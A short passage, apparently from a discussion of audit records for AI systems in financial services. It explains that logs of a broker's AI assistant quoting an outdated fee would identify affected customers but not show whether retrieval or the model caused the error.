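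If a broker's AI assistant quoted an outdated fee, the firm could search these records for every customer who received the wrong answer. But it could not tell whether the retrieval step or the model caused the error, because the records would not include the fee schedule the assistant retrieved.
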